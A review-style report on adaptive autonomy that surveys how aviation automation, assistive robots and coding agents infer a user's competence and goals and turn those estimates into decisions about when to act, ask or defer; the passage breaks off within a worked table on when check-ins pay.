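# Adaptive autonomy and user trust: when a system adjusts to what it thinks its user can do

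## What adaptive autonomy is and what is meant by trust

A system has adaptive autonomy if, during use, it adjusts how much it does without asking its user. Examples are an autopilot that takes over a task when its pilot is overloaded, and a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code) that asks for approval less often as its user keeps agreeing. Research on adaptive autonomy began in aviation in the 1970s and has spread in recent years to language-model agents, where the practical question is usually how often the agent should stop to consult its user.

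An accountant wants a script to reconcile her firm's bank statements with its ledger. She has never written Python, but she knows exactly which rules the script must enforce, such as when one payment may settle several invoices, how many days a transfer may take to clear, and which discrepancies a partner has to see. She gives the job to a coding agent, which has to decide how often to interrupt her. If it asks about every edit, she will spend the afternoon approving code she cannot read, but if it never asks, it will guess at matching rules that only she could have supplied. Each interruption is a check-in, a point where the system stops to ask the user for a decision, an approval or information.

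The user's competence, meaning her ability at the task, is hard to define. It includes the ability to catch and fix the agent's mistakes, and hers is uneven, since she would immediately notice a wrong total but miss the line of code that produced it. The agent can't tell from her job title or general intelligence how much to ask her, or about what.

### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. This is separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow job. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent has the means to do. An agent that can only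 call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy differently, as the most complex class of tasks on which an agent's success rate clears a threshold. This is a measure of capability. Most evaluations of agent autonomy also rely on capability tests, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks. Such a score is not much use to the accountant, because it would be the same whether the agent asked her forty questions or none. Feng and his co-authors suggest a different test, which is to run the agent alone on a benchmark, then add user involvement step by step and record the least involvement at which it passes. This test is less sound than their definition because its result also depends on capability, since a better model needs less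 help to pass.

Their five levels follow the role that the user plays.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | When the agent turns to the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | To offer suggestions, which wait for approval | Control the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan, divide tasks and work in parallel | Often, and in both directions | Edit the plan, take over the agent's work |
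| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and executes over long stretches | For feedback, preferences and expertise | Comment, pause, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Only at a blocker, such as a missing password or a consequential action | Approve or reject, and name in advance the actions that need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Never | Read the activity log, use an emergency off-switch |

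Suppose the accountant's agent treats her as a consultant. It drafts a plan, shows it to her, and then asks her questions from her own field, such as whether the script should split a transfer that covers three invoices, and how old an unmatched item may get before someone looks at it. She answers in ordinary sentences and the agent writes the code. She can pause the agent or send its work back.

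If the accountant is an approver instead, the agent displays its plan without inviting comment, settles the splitting rule and the age limit by itself, and stops only when it needs the ledger password or is about to post adjusting entries. It then asks her a yes-or-no question. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* draws the same contrast using a report. An agent at the approver level picks a format and asks for confirmation, while one at the consultant level asks what the report needs to contain. In the accountant's case, that difference determines whether her knowledge gets into the script at all.

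Feng and colleagues observe that an agent needs some knowledge of what expertise its user can contribute to consult her well. They also list rubber-stamping as an open problem for users who act as approvers. Even a careful user is likely to rubber-stamp questions about code if she cannot read it.

### Who changes the level, and what prompts the change

A developer can fix a system's level of autonomy in advance or let it change during use. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, makes this distinction for cockpit automation. Static automation keeps the same division of labour throughout, like an autopilot that the pilot can switch on or off but that does not respond to the pilot's workload. With adaptable automation, the pilot raises or lowers the level. Adaptive automation adjusts its own level, for instance by taking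 over tasks when it detects that the pilot's workload is too high and handing them back when the pilot has too little to do.

The difference between adaptable and adaptive is therefore whether the user or the system makes the adjustment. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, credit the distinction to Oppermann's work of 1994. The accountant's agent is adaptable if she can relax its "ask before every edit" setting, and adaptive if it stops asking on its own after she has approved a run of edits. Adaptable systems take time and attention that the user may not have to spare, and any comparison of the two has to weigh this against the trouble of a system that changes by itself.

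An adaptive system also needs a trigger, a condition that prompts the change. Feigh and her co-authors group triggers into operator, system, environment, task or mission, and time or place. Airliner alerting systems hold back minor warnings during takeoff and landing, a task trigger. Large wind turbines feather their blades when the wind passes a safe speed, an environment trigger. For a coding agent, the task trigger might be a change to payroll, where mistakes are expensive. The environment trigger might be working in the live ledger instead of a copy, and the system trigger might be a failing test.

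Changes in the user can also prompt the system to adjust. Her state, such as fatigue, stress or workload, changes within minutes or hours, while her competence changes over weeks or years. The aviation literature concentrated on state and considered ability mainly through its effect on state. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) pointed out that a superior pilot has resources to spare when an average pilot is working at the limit, so automation fixed for the average pilot underuses the superior one. They still proposed adapting to workload rather than to ability itself.

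Teaching software has used competence more directly, with tutoring systems adjusting how much they interact with a student as the student's expertise grows. Learners seem to expect this. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a study of *ChatWise*, a system that guided learners as they programmed or wrote. Most participants wanted the guidance to adapt automatically to their expertise, and they also wanted control over how it adapted. One programmer complained that the feedback was generic and should allow for experience, and another suggested that the system check whether the user understood the syntax.

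From here on, this report considers systems that adjust their autonomy to the user's competence and goals, both of which they must infer. The two are hard to tell apart because the same action can reflect either one. If the accountant deletes a check for duplicate payments that the agent added, she may have a good reason not to want it, or she may not have understood what it was for. The agent should leave the check out in the first case and explain it in the second.

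### Trust, reliance and calibration

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a decision or an act, and for a long time the research literature used the word in much the same way. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, still a standard reference, defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or a person. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is therefore a user's confidence in a system and willingness to depend on it, while reliance is what she actually delegates or accepts.

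Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An accountant may be quite sure that an agent could produce her monthly summary and still build it in a spreadsheet, because explaining the layout would take longer. People also sometimes rely on a system they doubt. If the books close tonight and nobody else in the office writes Python, the accountant may run the agent's script despite real doubts about it. Counting the scripts she accepts would misjudge her trust in both cases.

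Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's ability leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit they offered.

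Being wary does not make a user's trust well calibrated. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Calibration depends on whether trust changes with what the system can actually do, and how finely. Lee and See use "specificity" for trust that attaches to particular functions or moments instead of to the whole system. For example, the accountant should trust the agent's Python syntax more than the matching rules it guessed.

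People base this attitude on how well the automation performs, how it works, and what its designers built it for. The accountant can check whether the totals agree, and she may have a general idea of what the vendor intended, but she cannot tell from the code whether it is sound. Trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, according to research on trust between people that Lee and See review. If that is also true of trust in software, a user of low competence may lose confidence faster after one bad result than an expert who can see why it happened.

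An agent cannot observe a user's attitude, so Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, propose estimating trust partly from how far the user lets the agent proceed: preparing material in the background, suggesting a change for review, or making the change without asking again. Their example is a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but reviews its edits to the application. If the developer starts reviewing the test edits too after repeated errors, trust has probably dropped. They add that an agent should interpret delegation in light of the user's preferences, the task and their history together. The accountant with the late-night script, for example, delegated everything even though she had very little trust in the agent.

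### Where the idea comes from

After the Second World War, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, divided tasks between person and machine once, at the design stage. Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what each does better came to represent that approach. Raja Parasuraman traces the alternative, shifting the division during use, to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960, in a history that Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) assembled from people who had worked in the field, *Human-Automation Interaction Research*. William Rouse made it a concrete proposal in the 1970s. He later recalled that the pilots to whom he described it in 1974 and 1975 responded with anything from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", though by 1987 he found them positive, if still conservative. The US Navy then paid for research on cockpits that could reassign tasks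 in flight. Parasuraman and colleagues set out four triggers for reassigning tasks: mission events, measured workload, signals from the pilot's body and brain, and models of pilot performance. They admitted that design advice rested mostly on armchair analysis. Later experiments found that adaptive automation could partly offset uneven workload, complacency and loss of situation awareness. The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate let Apache helicopter pilots negotiate with the automation over who did what. By 2024 the field was large enough for *Adapting to the human* (Hauptman, Flathmann and McNeese, 2024) to review 60 articles from a single decade.

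The same problem arises with language-model agents. Coding agents came with permission settings and instruction files, which assume that users can state in advance how much supervision they want. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two preferred them only when something risky or unexpected came up. The researchers then built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from a developer's approvals, denials and corrections, checking in less often as approvals accumulate and more often after refusals. Its design was therefore based on the needs of people who could judge the code they were approving, and it mainly learns what a developer accepts. For someone like the accountant, acceptance is weak evidence of judgement. Oh and colleagues describe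 agents that would, in principle, go further by keeping a running model of the user's goals, attention, preferences and trust, and using it to choose how far to proceed.

### From evidence to reaction

The process has the same steps in cockpits and code editors. The system first gathers evidence about the user. For the accountant's agent, this means how she words her requests, the edits she makes, her answers to its questions, and perhaps records of earlier work. From this it forms a competence estimate, its current assessment of what she can do, along with a guess at her goals. A rule then converts the estimate into a level of autonomy, which sets how often the agent checks in and about what. She reacts by approving, overriding, complaining or going back to her spreadsheet, and her trust in the agent rises or falls.

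Each link can fail even when the others work. The agent may correctly conclude that she cannot read Python, but then follow a rule that gives it more independence when a user's ability is low, and so stop asking her about invoices too. Or the estimate and the rule may both be sensible, but she may still resent finding that the agent no longer asks her. Her reaction then becomes evidence for the next estimate. If she approves a change because she cannot read it, her approval looks the same in the record as informed consent.

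## How a system estimates a user's goals and ability

Designers have tried several ways to estimate a user's competence and guess her goals from what she does and says. The early attempts were in office software and powered wheelchairs, well before designers had language models to interpret conversations.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft Research started the Lumière project in 1993 to find out whether a program could work out what its user was trying to do and when she would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes the main prototype, built on Excel. The prototype used a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. In the network, the user's goal is the task she is attending to, and her needs are the information or automated actions that would reduce the time or effort the task takes. Her needs depend on her goal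 and her competence with the software, and they cause the behaviour that the program can log. The system uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible need from the log.

Before building the model, the researchers tested whether people could infer users' goals by watching them work. They gave spreadsheet tasks to volunteers of varying skill and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and offer advice. The advice actually came from Excel experts in another room, who watched a copy of each volunteer's screen. The experts could recognise goals this way, but they were usually unsure, and their wrong guesses misled volunteers, who took the bad advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as proof that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice, they became more cautious and began to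 phrase their advice conditionally.

The team drew its list of clues from these sessions: searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, undoing something just done, and taking a long route where a shortcut exists. None is conclusive. In one small network, a pause makes it more likely that the user would welcome help, but people also pause when distracted by something unrelated. Low expertise and a difficult task each make it more likely that the user needs help. Clues also lose their value as they age, so the team estimated a half-life for some of them, measured by the number of actions the user had taken since.

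To estimate competence, Lumière let users pick their own level from a menu and kept a lasting profile of which help topics a user had spent time on and which skill-indicating tasks she had completed. When the probability that she wanted help passed a threshold, the program offered it in a small window, which included a slider for changing the threshold.

Little of this reached the public. The Office Assistant, the animated character (by default a paperclip) that shipped with Office '97, covered many more goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each application. But it kept no lasting profile of the user, did not estimate the user's competence, and considered only a few recent, simple actions. Its Bayesian component worked only when the user asked for help. In *Lumiere Project*, his own account of the work, Horvitz explains that the unrequested tips came from a fairly simple set of rules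 the Office team added for bringing the character forward, and that he and his colleagues feared this would distract people.

Steven Sinofsky's memoir *Hardcore Software* describes the most notorious of these rules from the Office side. When someone opened a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the assistant remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter. Sinofsky calls this rule the real mistake. He also thinks the Bayesian approach was inadequate at the time because Office had too many commands for it to guess well, whereas Horvitz wanted later versions to use it to decide when to step in. Office '97 can't settle that disagreement, because it didn't use the Bayesian approach for that purpose. It is also poor evidence against competence estimates, because it left those out too. The letter rule probably guessed the goal correctly, but it made no attempt to judge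 whether the person needed help.

### Skill profiles from control signals

A powered wheelchair produces much more data about its user than a spreadsheet does, because the driver issues commands continuously. *Navigation Skills Based Profiling For Collaborative Wheelchair Control* (2011) describes a chair that blends the driver's commands with its own and weights each by how efficient it is at that moment, so the better someone drives, the more control they have. To add help before the driving gets worse, the system also estimates the driver's skill in each kind of situation by comparison with a baseline driver. In *Reactive adapted assistance for wheelchair navigation based on a standard skill profile*, Fdez-Carmona, Urdiales and Sandoval note that momentary efficiency can change abruptly, whereas a profile gives a steadier estimate. Their profile is based on how smooth the driver's commands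 are and how directly they lead to the destination.

Signals like these track difficulty only roughly. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, asked 20 people, eight of them with spinal cord injuries, to steer a robot arm through household tasks such as pouring cereal or putting a plate in a rack. Each person used a joystick, a set of head-operated switches, and a switch operated by sipping and puffing air, and rated how hard each task was. The smoothness of the arm's path correlated most strongly with these ratings, at −0.47 among the injured participants and −0.65 among the others, so it accounted for about 22% and 42% of the variation. People also issued commands and switched control modes more often when they found a task hard. Heart-rate variability showed no relation to difficulty.

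The choice of controller strongly affected all the signals from the user's input. Someone steering with a one-dimensional device has to switch among six modes to move the arm in every direction, however skilled they are, so the number of mode switches partly depends on the equipment. The two groups also differed in how hard they found the joystick. A system that uses a baseline from uninjured drivers could therefore misjudge the people the chair is meant for.

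Judging ability by how directly a user travels also requires knowing the destination. A wheelchair that scores its driver against a straight path to the door will underrate her ability if she swings wide to greet a neighbour.

### Language models as raters

Users of coding agents leave richer evidence in the sentences they write. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. A language model rated each user's apparent expertise from the transcript on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they more often corrected the agent or were corrected by it.

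The rating applies to the task, regardless of job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. The study's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but catches the case that her script mishandles at month-end. Rating her an expert makes sense for predicting whether a session will succeed, but it is less helpful for deciding which check-ins she can answer, because she would get the same high score for a question about error handling as for one about invoices.

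Job title was a weak predictor of results. People in software occupations reached verified success (backed by hard evidence such as passing tests) in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else. Rated expertise was a stronger predictor. Comparing similar kinds of work, Anthropic found verified success in 15% of novice sessions and in 28% to 33% of those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time, versus 5% to 7% for the rest.

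In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about twelve in expert sessions. Once Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with only 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 41% more, whereas the raw gap is 140%. Much of the raw gap is therefore associated with what experts work on and when, and some of the remainder probably reflects longer and more exact instructions, so the gap alone doesn't show that the agent gave experts more autonomy.

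Anthropic made these ratings for research after the sessions had ended, so they did not steer the agent. Using the same method live would be harder, because a typical session has only about four exchanges and the rater would have to judge from the first one or two. Accuracy is also hard to check. The classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, but Anthropic warns that human raters may not provide a reliable standard because the sessions are so long and complicated. The signal about who corrects whom also depends on the agent being right when it corrects the user.

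### Probing a model's activations

An agent could rerun a rating like Anthropic's after every message, at the price of an extra model call each time. Probing is cheaper. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers. To build one, researchers gather conversations in which they already know some attribute of the user, record the activations, and fit a set of weights. The usual form is

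p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The agent's own model computes h anyway, so the estimate costs almost nothing and can change with each message.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues trained probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activations of an open-weight chat model in Meta's Llama family. They trained the probes on conversations that language models had made up, then showed the estimates to users.

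None of these four attributes is competence. A probe could correctly identify the accountant as highly educated without revealing anything about her Python skills. A probe for competence needs training conversations with competence labels, and if those labels come from a transcript rater, the probe will learn the rater's errors too. If a language model invents the conversations, the probe may also learn how that model portrays novices. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it when choosing what to do.

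### Asking the user

Passive methods all have little evidence at the start of a conversation. Cao and Huang (2026) measured this problem in *Clarify User Expertise*, with one question as the only evidence. They took 50 exam questions each from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic disciplines, and ARC-MCAS, which contains school science questions from Massachusetts. The language model GPT-4o judged five times per question who might be asking, on five levels from novice to expert or "unknown". Fleiss' kappa measures how well the five runs agree, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

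| How the model judged expertise | MMLU-Pro: kappa | MMLU-Pro: "unknown" | ARC-MCAS: kappa | ARC-MCAS: "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.41 | 28% | 0.31 | 83% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.28 | 26% | 0.70 | 90% |
| Majority vote over several samples | 0.85 | 32% | 0.75 | 87% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 0.36 | 26% | 0.72 | 94% |

The high kappas are misleading because voting makes almost any guess stable, and on the school questions the model's answers agreed across runs mostly because they were "unknown". Cao and Huang count "unknown" as a failure, but it is often the right answer for an exam question with no context, since a professor and a pupil could paste in the same words. The results on MMLU-Pro are more worrying. There the model usually chose a level, but without voting it often chose a different one on the next run.

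Cao and Huang's remedy, a method called PASSING, has the agent ask questions before it answers. The agent fills in a form recording what the user knows, what kind of information she relies on, how she sorts the important from the unimportant, how she reaches decisions, and how personally invested she is. It follows 13 strategies for what to ask and 8 for how to ask it, all derived from practice conversations with simulated users. Each simulated user knew only the concepts suited to its assigned level, and some could refuse to answer, which pushed the system towards questions that people would tolerate.

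In one example, a user asks why telescopes with large apertures can see fainter objects. The agent asks whether the user knows what light-gathering power is and how it differs from magnification. The user had thought a bigger aperture was mainly for zooming in. The agent then asks how one would collect more rainwater, and the user guesses that a wider opening would collect more rain, and more light too. The agent classifies the user as an "advanced beginner" and explains that the light collected depends on the aperture's area, so doubling the diameter roughly quadruples it.

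PASSING needed 1.2 questions on average. Without questions, the comparison methods placed simulated users at the right level 16% to 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five levels. With questions, accuracy rose to between 77% and 87%, and 97% of the estimates fell within one level of the right one. Across the two models and two datasets, PASSING placed 64 of 66 simulated novices correctly but rated 31 of 66 simulated experts too low. One or two questions are enough to reveal a gap in someone's knowledge but seldom let an expert show everything she knows.

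In the test with people, ten graduate students in computer science and AI followed a guide to play users at all five levels, and accuracy fell to between 56% and 77%. The students were only playing novices, so it is unknown how well the method would place real ones. The benefit to users is also uncertain. The simulated users found the tailored answers only about 4% easier to understand, while the students, who knew which level they were playing, scored them more than a point higher on a five-point scale. Cao and Huang used the estimate only to tailor explanations, and did not test whether it would help an agent decide how much to do on its own.

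Questions also take attention, and one or two before every answer would wear out anyone who sends an agent thirty requests in an afternoon. Horvitz and colleagues' approach for Lumière was to compute the value of information and ask only when the likely answers were worth the interruption. The accountant's agent has no reason to ask whether she knows Python if it would write the same script either way, but it has good reason to ask if the answer decides whether she or a colleague reviews the code.

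### Ability that changes during the session

An estimate goes out of date as the user learns. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, built a simulated user to test whether assistants adjust to this. The simulation represents a topic as a network of concepts, some of which are prerequisites for others, and labels each concept as unknown, difficult, partly understood or well known. A good explanation moves a concept up one level if the user has the prerequisites and the assistant hasn't introduced too much at once.

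To check the simulator, Lee and colleagues collected 705 sessions in which real people worked with assistants on competition mathematics or on questions from professional fields. Where people's results clearly favoured one assistant, the simulator favoured the same one 73% of the time in mathematics and 74% in the professional fields, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was highest for novices, at 23 of 25 comparisons, and no better than chance for intermediate users in mathematics.

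KnowSim then tested nine language models on its simulated users. Of the concepts that the models explained to novices, 65% were wasted, either because the novice lacked the prerequisites or because the reply contained too much. For advanced users, 89% of the explanations covered things they already knew. Some of that repetition is unavoidable, since a simulated advanced user starts out knowing most of the topic and any complete answer will repeat some of it. Still, the models made opposite errors with novices and advanced users, as one would expect if they hardly adjusted to the user. KnowSim tests whether explanations fit the user, not how often an assistant should check in.

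In the human sessions on mathematics, participants took a test before and after each conversation. Those who rated the interaction more highly tended to have learned slightly less (a correlation of −0.27), so an agent that treats satisfaction as evidence of understanding can overestimate the user's ability.

Lee and colleagues also found that simulated users took up 71% to 78% of the concepts in a topic, while real users took up 48% to 56%. They attribute this to people skipping what they find irrelevant. If the accountant never mentions time zones, an agent can't tell whether she has overlooked them or has no foreign transfers.

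### Mistakes and different aims

The same ambiguity affects every method that infers ability from behaviour. What a person does depends on what she wants and on how well she can get it, and the system sees only the combined result. For any action, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal, competence | action) ∝ P(action | goal, competence) × P(goal, competence)

If a skilled user with an unusual goal and an unskilled user with the usual goal are equally likely to take an action, a system that observes the action can distinguish them only by its prior assumptions. For example, someone who loses a chess game to a child may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose.

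In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a system can't learn both a person's goals and how those goals lead to behaviour just by observing the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what someone wants from what they do, therefore has to assume something about how goals lead to behaviour, for instance that people choose the best action most of the time. Without such an assumption, the same behaviour fits a person who pursues a goal perfectly, a person who pursues the opposite goal and gets everything backwards, and a person who has no goal and acts out of habit. More observations don't help, because all three explanations predict every action equally well. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because the other two are about as simple as the first.

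Designers get around this by adding assumptions. Lumière's experts supplied probabilities for how people with a given need behave. Wheelchair profiles assume that drivers want to go smoothly and directly to a destination. Asking the user a question also requires an assumption, but it is usually safe to assume that people answer more or less truthfully. If the accountant deletes the check for duplicate payments, her agent can ask why. "The bank already filters those" and "I thought it was slowing things down" would be different explanations for the same deletion.

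PASSING covers only ability, and most work on clarifying questions covers only what the user meant. An agent that adjusts its autonomy needs to estimate both, because a mistake about one distorts its estimate of the other.

### A rejected plan

A small constructed example shows how the distortion arises. The accountant's agent proposes a plan and she rejects it. The agent considers two possibilities and starts with even odds between them. If she is an expert, she rejects a plan only when it is wrong. If she is a novice, she rejects 10% of plans at random, whether they are right or wrong. Let q be the probability that the agent assigns to its plan being right. An expert then rejects the plan with probability 1 − q and a novice with probability 0.1, so after the rejection

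P(expert) = (1 − q) / ((1 − q) + 0.1)

Suppose an accountant rejects an agent's plan, and the agent initially considers her equally likely to be an expert or a novice. It assumes that experts reject only wrong plans and that novices reject 10% of plans regardless of quality. If the agent thinks its plans are right 70% of the time, it expects an expert to reject 30% of them, so the probability that she is an expert rises to 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. If it thinks its plans are right 98% of the time, it expects an expert to reject only 2%, and the probability falls to 0.02 / 0.12, or about 0.17. The same rejection makes her look like an expert in the first case and a novice in the second. At 90%, experts and novices reject plans equally often, so a rejection carries no information about her ability.

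If the agent is right 98% of the time, 0.17 is the correct answer, because most rejections would then come from people who reject at random. But an overconfident agent can mistake an expert for a novice. Suppose its plans are right only 70% of the time, and the accountant, who is an expert, reviews ten of them, approving the seven good ones and rejecting the three bad ones. An agent with an accurate view of its own reliability ends up 82% sure that she is an expert. An agent that believes it is right 98% of the time ends up only 1.4% sure, because it treats each of her correct rejections as evidence that she is not an expert.

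The agent's confidence in its plan should also account for its doubt about her goal. It may be 98% sure that a script will do what it intends but only 70% sure that this is what she wants. The plan is right only if both are true, so q is about 0.69, and if she rejects the plan, the probability that she is an expert is 0.76. If the agent leaves out its doubt about the goal, that probability is again 0.17, and the agent will attribute a disagreement about the script's purpose to her lack of skill.

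## How the estimate sets the level of autonomy

A system needs a rule to turn its estimate of the user's goals and ability into a decision to act, ask or hold back. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) contains one of the simplest rules, in which the system chooses the option with the highest expected gain for the user.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz developed the rule for LookOut, a program that read whichever email the user had open in Microsoft Outlook and could turn it into a calendar appointment. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability p that she wanted to schedule something. Let b be the benefit of acting when she does want this, compared with doing nothing, and h the harm of acting when she doesn't. The expected gain from acting is p·b − (1 − p)·h, which is positive when

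p > h / (h + b)

If b is 0.6 and h is 0.9, for example, the program should act once p passes 0.6. Asking helps her less than acting if she wants the appointment, because she has to answer, but it bothers her less if she doesn't want it. Suppose that asking gains 0.4 when she wants the appointment and loses 0.2 when she doesn't. The program should then do nothing while p is below 0.33, ask while it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act above 0.78. LookOut's users could tell the program how good or bad each outcome was for them, or set the two thresholds themselves.

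The thresholds change with the user's situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is absorbed in something else, because an unwanted calendar window does more harm then. It falls when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the program does nothing.

Competence affects both quantities, though it does not appear in the formula. An able user gains less from help, so b is smaller. She can also undo a mistake more easily, so h is smaller too. If only b falls, from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold for acting rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If h also falls to 0.3, the threshold drops to 0.5. Horvitz's rule therefore does not determine whether a program should do more or less for a skilled user, because that depends on which effect is larger.

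### Blending the user's control with the machine's

A robot that shares the steering with its user can adjust its share continuously. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many ways of helping someone steer a robot fit one formula:

robot's movement = (1 − α)·U + α·P

U is the user's command, P is the movement the robot predicts she wants, and α, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share of control. They proposed increasing α with the robot's confidence in the goal it has inferred. In their experiment, confidence rose as the user's input brought the arm closer to the predicted object.

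In a study by Dragan and Srinivasa, eight students steered a robot arm towards one of two objects on a table. In the timid mode, the robot took more control as its confidence rose, but never full control. In the aggressive mode, it took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers set the robot to predict the right object in half of the tasks. In the rest, it headed for the wrong one until the student steered closer to the right one. On hard tasks with the right prediction, every student was faster in the aggressive mode. When the prediction was wrong, the aggressive mode was much slower, and the researchers estimated that it would save time overall only if the robot was wrong in less than 16% of cases. Some students preferred the timid mode on easy tasks even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements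 without noticing that they were no longer steering.

In the journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the machine's share of control should depend on its confidence in the user as well as in itself. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes one way to do this, in a system for moving a robot arm through a brain-computer interface. The machine's share grows with how sure it is of the user's goal, but the user always keeps a minimum share, which the designers adapt to her needs and ability. Her share also rises when her commands differ sharply from the machine's plan, so that she can depart from that plan.

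The level of autonomy depends on how the robot's confidence is measured. If a robot's set of possible goals contains two objects and the user reaches for a third, one of the two will still look more likely than the other, and the robot may steer towards it with high confidence. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes measuring how well the most likely goal explains the user's commands, and leaving the user in control when it explains them poorly. But commands can also fit poorly because the user steers badly towards an object that is in the set, so a robot that follows this rule would tend to give the least help to the users who steer worst.

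Javdani and colleagues (2017) argue that a system that waits to settle on one goal before assisting gives little help, because it often cannot predict the goal with confidence until the user has nearly reached it. Their alternative keeps a probability for every goal and takes the action that is best on average. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, show that this algorithm adds up the evidence for each goal without limit, so a user who changes her mind must work against all the evidence she has already supplied. The longer she has pursued the old goal, the more effort this takes. They suggest letting old evidence fade. They also show that she can get only movements that suit some mix of the goals on the system's list, and compare the experience to driving a car whose speed can be changed only through cruise control.

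Blending the person's input with the robot's is still common. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for teaching robots through human corrections, gives the person more control when the robot is uncertain or the two disagree. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, 32 of which used blending. Evidence about users is limited, since 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants and the rest had a median of ten.

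### When a check-in pays

These rules assume that the user knows what she wants and can say it. A coding agent also has to consider whether she could spot a mistake in the plan it shows her. A made-up example shows the trade-off.

Suppose that a correct job is worth 1 and that an error nobody catches costs L. The agent is right with probability q, so if it acts alone, the expected value is q − (1 − q)·L. If it checks in first, the user spends k in time and attention and catches a wrong plan with probability c. The agent then fixes the plan, and the job is worth 1 after all. The expected value of asking is

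q + (1 − q)·[c − (1 − c)·L] − k

Subtracting the value of acting alone leaves (1 − q)·c·(1 + L) − k. The factor 1 + L is there because catching an error turns a loss of L into a gain of 1. Asking therefore pays when

c > k / ((1 − q)·(1 + L))

With q = 0.9, L = 4 and k = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 / (0.1 × 5) = 0.4. The agent should consult users who would catch at least four errors in ten and act alone for everyone else. The least able users get the most autonomous agent because a check-in burdens them as much as it burdens an expert but prevents fewer errors.

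This result is fragile, though, because it assumes that an uncaught error does the same harm whoever the user is. People who are good at spotting errors are usually also good at repairing the damage. Suppose instead that the harm is L = 9(1 − c), which shrinks as ability grows.

| User's chance of catching an error (c) | Gain from asking if L is always 4 | L if able users repair damage better | Gain from asking with that L |
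|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.100 | 7.2 | −0.036 |
| 0.5 | +0.050 | 4.5 | +0.075 |
| 0.9 | +0.250 | 0.9 | −0.029 |

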